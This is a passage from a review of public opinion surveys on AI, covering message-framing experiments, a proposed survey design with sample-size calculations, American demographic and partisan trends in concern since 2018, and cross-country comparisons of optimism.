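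People in every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, but rated their impact about the same. As in the German survey of 71 statements, people probably didn't mean their ratings literally, since that would imply that human extinction matters no more than biased software.

The experiments measure what individuals think just after reading a few headlines. *Nature* or a parliament could still give present harms less attention because it gives so much to existential risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that it doesn't settle how institutions set their agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention.

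Warnings of extinction may also raise less concern than warnings about harms to everyday life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people find extinction hard to relate to themselves and avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. However, they were studying how to mobilise the public, not how people weigh risks against benefits.

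### Describing AI as a computer process

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit, advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports three experiments with 7,867 American adults. The experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so some participants answered before ChatGPT was released and others after.

Each participant read a short message for at least 30 seconds, or no message, and then answered questions about AI. The messages included definitions, metaphors and appeals to values such as fairness. FrameWorks converted the answers to scores from 0 to 100. These were some of the results compared with people who read nothing:

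- Two explanations of how people choose the data, design the system and interpret its results reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 per cent.
- A message that AI "amplifies" society's biases reduced the belief that AI is unbiased by 4 per cent, and raised the belief that biased AI causes harm by nearly 4 per cent.
- A message that AI "echoes" society's biases raised the belief that biased generative AI causes harm by about 2 per cent. A version that added the interests of powerful people raised it by 6.5 per cent.

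These effects are modest, and some are probably overestimates. FrameWorks tested 32 messages on several outcomes each, and the published figures are those that support its recommendations. It also counted as marginal evidence some effects that missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Several messages stated what participants were then asked about, so their effects may partly reflect people repeating what they had just read.

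FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and then to add that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In focus groups and interviews, this explanation seemed to reassure people who had feared that AI might take over, and they began to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control.

This suggests that a one-sentence definition could lower agreement that AI threatens humanity. But the evidence comes from small-group conversations, not a randomised comparison of how afraid people were. The pilot survey of 250 people did assign definitions at random, and only 21 per cent said that reading one had changed their understanding of AI.

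The reassurance also may not correct a mistake. FrameWorks treats fear of a takeover as a misconception about what AI is, but a system wouldn't need to be conscious to escape human control or do great damage. Someone who stops being afraid after learning that AI has no feelings may have been afraid for a bad reason, but there may still be good reasons for fear. FrameWorks warns that the sentence could also backfire by making AI sound objective and free of error.

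The experiments did not measure how much benefit people expect from AI, so they can't show whether any message changes the balance. A message about bias might raise perceived risk without changing perceived benefit, or it might lower both by making AI seem less impressive.

### Why the five-domain battery can't separate domain from wording

In the five-domain surveys, the statements differ in both domain and wording, so a difference between two answers may come from either. A larger sample would measure the combined effect more precisely but would not separate the two.

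Each respondent also rated all the statements, so one answer could influence the next. A person who has just given job losses a 6 may feel that the end of humanity deserves a 7, though they might have given it a 5 on its own. Someone else may repeat the same answer to appear consistent. Randomizing the order of the statements spreads these influences evenly over the domains but doesn't remove them.

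Zhang and Dafoe assigned their 13 governance challenges to respondents at random, but the challenges differed in both wording and subject. Another experiment in their survey is a better model. Respondents rated AI research in either the United States or China, and the two versions of the question differed only in the name of the country. Forty-six per cent rated American research as above average or the best in the world, compared with 52 per cent for Chinese research. This small gap must come from how people see the two countries, or from chance.

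### An experiment on domain and wording

The same approach would work for the five domains. Each respondent would rate one statement that over the next ten years, AI will greatly improve (or greatly worsen) the country's economy, its protection from war, the government's ability to do its work, the quality of elections or humanity's chances of survival. A computer would randomly assign people to ten groups, one for the benefit version and one for the risk version of each domain.

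The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference that researchers want to detect. For a difference δ between the means of two cells, when answers have a standard deviation of σ, the number per cell is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The German answers had standard deviations of 1.6 to 1.8, so 1.7 is a reasonable value for σ. To detect a difference of 0.2 points,

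n = 2 × 7.84 × 2.89 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 1,130

Ten cells would therefore need about 11,300 people, slightly more than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments together.

A sample of 11,300 people is enough to compare two ratings, such as the perceived risk to elections and to the economy. Comparing the risk-benefit gaps of two domains takes more people, because each gap is a difference between two means and the chance errors of all four means add up. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between two gaps requires about 2,270 people per cell, or 22,700 in all. With 11,300, researchers could reliably detect only differences between gaps of about 0.28 or more.

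That would be more than enough to detect the largest German difference, 0.86 points between existential threats and the economy. Detecting the 0.16-point difference between existential threats and elections would require about 35,000 people. Detecting the 0.04-point difference between existential threats and state capacity would require more than half a million, which is a good reason to disregard the order of those two.

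A smaller study could ask each person to rate both the benefit and the risk in one domain, in random order. If the two ratings are unrelated, about 11,300 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2 between two gaps. But the first rating may influence the second. Researchers could check for this by comparing ratings of the same statement from people who saw it first and people who saw it second.

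Matched wording has a drawback too, because it is less specific. "Greatly worsen the economy" could mean unemployment to one person and inflation to another, whereas the original battery asks specifically about jobs. No wording can make the domains equally serious, since worse chances of survival are graver than a worse economy. The experiment should keep that difference because it comes from the domains themselves.

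The experiment could test wording at the same time. Half the people in each cell would read that AI "will" have the effect and half that it "could". Averaged over all ten cells, 11,300 people would be enough to detect a difference between the two verbs as small as 0.09 points. Researchers would also see whether "could" raises agreement with risks more than agreement with benefits. Softer wording would have to do this to widen the gap when both statements use the same verb.

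## Who sees more benefit or more risk, and have views moved since 2018?

In the United States, men and people with more education or money tend to see more benefit in AI than women and people with less, as they have since 2018. Young adults used to worry less about AI than older adults but no longer do, and Republicans have become less concerned while Democrats have become more concerned. Americans overall became much more concerned between late 2022 and the summer of 2023, and their level of concern has hardly changed since.

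### Who is more positive in the United States?

In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin-Madison asked Americans how beneficial and how risky AI will be for society. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years will be positive, negative, or equally positive and negative. The 2025 columns show the share who chose one of the two highest answers. The 2026 columns show the share who expected a positive or a negative impact, combining "very" and "somewhat" answers.

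| Group | High benefit, 2025 | High risk, 2025 | Positive, 2026 | Negative, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 45% | 22% | 36% |
| Women | 22% | 51% | 11% | 43% |
| Youngest (18–25 in 2025, 18–29 in 2026) | 24% | 57% | 14% | 48% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 44% | 15% | 35% |
| Four-year degree | 28% | 48% | – | – |
| High school or less | 21% | 48% | – | – |
| Democrats | 27% | 49% | 14% | 43% |
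| Republicans | 29% | 47% | 19% | 37% |

Women are more negative on all four measures, as they were in 2018, when their support for developing AI was 12 points below men's. Lack of experience does not obviously explain the gap. According to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 47 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men now use chatbots, whereas men were 11 points ahead in 2024. But men are more likely to use chatbots every day (27 against 20 per cent) and to find them helpful for productivity (35 against 25 per cent), so women may get less out of them.

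People with a degree were seven points more likely than those with a high school education or less to see a high benefit to society from AI, but equally likely to see a high risk. Their risk figures were also equal in the 2020 survey by Calice and colleagues, at 33 per cent each. In 2025, 61 per cent of graduates supported industry funding for AI research, compared with 39 per cent of the least educated group. Graduates therefore seem to support AI more because they expect more benefit from it, not because they fear it less.

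Other measures of familiarity with AI and science show the same pattern. In the 2026 survey, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than those who had heard a little to expect a positive impact on society (20 against 13 per cent), but about equally likely to expect a negative one (39 against 41 per cent). In the 2025 survey, people with the most confidence in science as an institution were twice as likely as those with the least to see a high benefit (37 against 18 per cent), but perceptions of risk differed much less (48 against 53 per cent).

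People with high incomes are more optimistic about AI than people with low incomes, especially about its effect on them personally. Pew Research Center found that 34 per cent of people with high incomes expected AI to affect them positively, twice the share among people with low incomes. When asked about society, 23 per cent of people with high incomes and 14 per cent of those with low incomes expected a positive effect. This fits the earlier finding that well-paid workers are more likely to expect AI to improve their jobs.

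### Have the parties changed places?

Democrats were more supportive of AI than Republicans in 2018 and again in 2020, when 55 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans supported its use. Democrats were also less worried about AI's growing role in daily life, but *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) shows that this difference has gone. The share of Democrats who felt more concerned than excited rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2025.

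Confidence in the government changed more sharply. In 2026, 74 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 54 per cent in 2024, while the Republican share fell from 70 to 61 per cent, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The likely reason is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one in January 2025. By that spring, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI (54 per cent) than trusted the US (36 per cent).

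The change of president can't fully explain the rise in Democrats' concern, because most of it came before 2024, under a president of their own party. But answers to a poll on trust in AI regulation do depend partly on who is in office.

### What changed between 2020 and 2025?

The two University of Wisconsin-Madison surveys are more than five years apart and ask about benefit and risk separately, so it is tempting to compare them. The table shows the share of respondents who chose one of the top two of five answers.

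| AI's effect on... | High risk, 2020 | High risk, 2025 | High benefit, 2020 | High benefit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You personally" (both years) | 22.9% | 24.1% | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| "Most Americans" (2020), "the average American" (2025) | 29.4% | 34.7% | 19.7% | 22.7% |
| "Democratic society" (2020), "society" (2025) | 32.8% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 25.5% |

The best comparison comes from the questions about the respondent personally, which had the same wording in both surveys. Between 2020 and 2025, perceived benefit rose by more than seven points, too much to be chance, while perceived risk hardly changed. In 2020, the share of people who saw high risk was five points larger than the share who saw high benefit, but by 2025 the high-benefit share was about one point larger. The share who saw little or no benefit for themselves fell from 41 to 32 per cent. Chatbots became popular between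 the two surveys and are a likely reason, though neither survey tested this.

The 16-point rise in perceived risk to society is the largest change in the table but also the least reliable, because the question changed from asking about *democratic* society to asking about society as a whole. Someone who fears that AI will destroy jobs or make people lonely may see no particular danger to democratic society, but can count those harms under the broader question. Perceived risk to most or average Americans, where the wording changed much less, rose five points. This suggests that people did come to see more risk to others, but by less than 16 points.

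The different panels and the longer definition of AI in 2025 also complicate the comparison. One company's panel may include more people who like or use AI than another's, which could also explain some of the rise in perceived personal benefit. It is unclear which answer options respondents saw in 2025, because the report labels the top two "mostly" and "very" in one table and "very" and "extremely" in others. If respondents saw the stronger labels, fewer would have chosen the top answers, and the real rise in perceived benefit would be larger than it looks.

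Worry rose more among the youngest adults than among the oldest between 2020 and 2025, and this difference is hard to attribute to changes in question wording or survey panels. In 2020, the youngest adults were no more worried than others, with 31 per cent of 18- to 25-year-olds and 33 per cent of people aged 65 and over seeing a high risk. By 2025, the figures were 57 and 44 per cent. To produce this, the new wording would have had to affect young people more than twice as much as old people. The share who saw a high benefit to society rose in every age group except the youngest.

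### Concern since late 2022

The clearest evidence of change comes from Pew Research Center, which has asked in the same words since December 2022 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. A November 2021 survey referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" instead, so it is safer to leave it out. The table shows the share who felt more concerned than excited, with the figures by age from McClain and Park.

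| Age | Dec. 2022 | Summer 2023 | Aug. 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern rose by 14 points in about eight months and then stopped rising. The first survey took place two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and by the second, many people had tried a chatbot or read warnings about AI from prominent researchers. The series can't show which mattered more.

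Overall concern has been steady since 2023, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. People aged 65 and over were 16 points more likely than the youngest adults to be concerned in December 2022, and four points more likely in June 2026.

Americans can become more concerned about AI while still seeing its benefits, because the question asks which feeling is stronger. A person who expects somewhat more good from AI than before, but a lot more harm, would move from "equally" to "more concerned". Between the first two surveys, the share who felt equally concerned and excited fell by ten points, while the share who felt more excited fell by only five. The rise in concern here is therefore compatible with the rise in perceived personal benefit in the Wisconsin surveys.

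Young adults' views also show that using AI doesn't necessarily make people like it. Two thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 per cent of people aged 65 and over, yet the younger group is more likely to expect AI to harm society, by 13 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because 21 per cent of the oldest group were unsure, compared with 8 per cent of the youngest. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap is about 8 points.

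Part of the reason young adults are pessimistic may be that they have most of their working lives ahead of them and have become much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. They are also divided over whether chatbots help their creativity (25 per cent) or hurt it (20 per cent).

### Which countries are most optimistic?

Ipsos surveys opinion on AI in about 30 countries each year. In 2025, an average of 52 per cent of respondents were excited about products and services that use AI and 53 per cent were nervous about them, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. Excitement and nervousness were again almost equally common in the latest edition, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, and many people felt both. People in Asia and Latin America were more likely than average to be excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks.

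Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on AI, finds that the share of people in Ipsos surveys who see more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025 in many, but not all, of the countries. The rise in American concern doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Ipsos asks about products and services, which people can often choose to use or avoid, while the American question is about AI's spread through daily life.

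Some evidence of Asian optimism about AI is weaker than it looks. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) calls Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic and reports that more than 80 per cent of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. That figure would also include people who expect the change to be harmful, such as those who expect to lose their jobs to AI.

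An older survey shows that the divide predates chatbots. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports on an online Ipsos survey of 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Ipsos asked those who had heard of AI about its long-term effect on society. The table leaves out three less common answers.

| Country | Mostly good | Mostly bad | Either, depending on what happens |
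|---|---|---|---|
| India | 51% | 8% | 26% |
| Brazil | 38% | 7% | 41% |
| Nigeria | 37% | 4% | 48% |
| South Korea | 23% | 8% | 60% |
| United States | 21% | 17% | 40% |
| Canada | 20% | 15% | 39% |
| Australia | 18% | 14% | 43% |
| France | 18% | 14% | 42% |

In 2019, a country's level of development predicted its optimism about AI better than its continent did. India and South Korea are both in Asia, but their answers differed widely. South Koreans were only slightly more likely than Americans to expect mostly good effects, but half as likely to expect mostly bad ones. When respondents described their feelings about AI in their own words, 36 per cent of Indians expressed excitement, compared with 6 per cent of South Koreans. South Koreans more often called AI useful. Brazilians and Nigerians were closer to Indians than South Koreans were.

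### Why are people in parts of Asia more optimistic?

One explanation is that people welcome AI where they expect their economy to do well. Ipsos finds that excitement about AI seems to go with a country's economic outlook. However, countries with good prospects also tend to have younger populations and different news media, and these influences are hard to separate in a comparison of 30 countries. Brazil also doesn't fit this explanation well, because its economy was barely growing in 2019. People in poorer countries may instead see more that AI could improve. For example, an AI diagnosis is a bigger improvement for somebody who has no doctor nearby. In Nigeria, 78 per cent expected AI to lead to better healthcare, compared with 56 per cent across all eight countries surveyed.

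Trust in government could matter as well, since people may fear AI less if they expect someone to control it. There is some support for this in the United States, where Republicans became less concerned about AI as they gained confidence in the government's ability to regulate it, and Democrats moved the other way. But party leaders and partisan media could have caused the changes in both confidence and concern. Trust in a particular government also can't explain why people in both Taiwan and China rated AI's benefits highly in the nine-country survey.

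In the Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 41 per cent of Asian Americans expected AI to have a positive impact on them personally and 20 per cent a negative one. They were the only racial or ethnic group in which optimists outnumbered pessimists, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for gender, age, income and education. Asian Americans live with the same economy and government as other Americans, so national growth and trust in an Asian government can hardly explain their optimism. Familiarity with the technology may help explain it, since 70 per cent of them use chatbots, compared with 49 per cent of all adults, and many work in technology. The survey included only Asian Americans who speak English, so the results may be a poor guide to opinion in Asia.

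A habit of agreeing with statements can't account for the 2019 results, because respondents chose between "mostly good", "mostly bad" and other answers. The results could, however, reflect a wish to give the answer that seemed welcome. Kelley and colleagues warn that members of Indian survey panels are especially prone to this, which could inflate both the 51 per cent figure and the excitement Indians expressed in their own words.

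The samples are also unrepresentative. Online panels in poorer countries contain too many city dwellers, and the Indian respondents were 70 per cent male and 30 years old on average. If men were 11 points more positive than women in India, as they are in the United States, a sample with equal numbers of men and women would lower the Indian figure by only about two points, compared with the 30-point difference between the two countries. The effect of leaving out villagers is unknown and could be much larger.

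Still, online samples can't be the whole explanation. The World Risk Poll of 2019, which interviewed random samples by telephone or face to face, also found more favourable views in Asia than in Western countries. And nearly everyone in South Korea is online, so a shortage of rural respondents is unlikely to explain its low level of pessimism.

Economic hopes seem the most promising explanation for why views of AI differ between countries, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers could test this explanation better by asking random samples in several countries about AI, their economic prospects and their trust in government. If economic hopes are the reason, the gap between, say, Indians' and Americans' views should be smaller among people with equally good prospects.

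### Do the same traits matter in every country?

Most of the evidence on age, gender and party is American, and these traits may matter less elsewhere. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found such differences in their March 2024 comparison of Germany and the United States, in which people rated how important four aims were to them in choosing an AI service.

In Germany, people who used AI little attached much less importance to these aims than frequent users did, while light and heavy users in the United States gave similar answers. Support for free speech also predicted Germans' answers better than Americans'. Gender mattered more in the United States. Women in both countries cared more than men about preventing harmful output, but the gap was 0.40 points larger among Americans on a 7-point scale. The gender gap on reducing bias was 0.41 points larger. The researchers also say political ideology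 had more influence in the United States on how much people valued presenting an ideal society, but their published estimates don't clearly support this.

They attribute this to AI being more present in American life, so that even people who rarely use it have formed opinions about it. Opinions depend more on personal experience in Germany, where 27 per cent of respondents never used AI, compared with 11 per cent of Americans. If this explanation is right, the opinions of German users and non-users should become more alike as AI spreads.

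The samples may also explain this result. The Americans came from Prolific, whose members regularly take part in online studies, so even the light users among them were probably at ease with technology. Many Americans also rated accuracy close to the top of the scale, with a mean of 6.02 against 5.14 in Germany, which left heavy users little room to rate it higher. The survey measured what people want from AI services, not how much benefit or harm they expect, so it is a reason to check whether differences between groups of Americans hold elsewhere, but it can't show that they don't.
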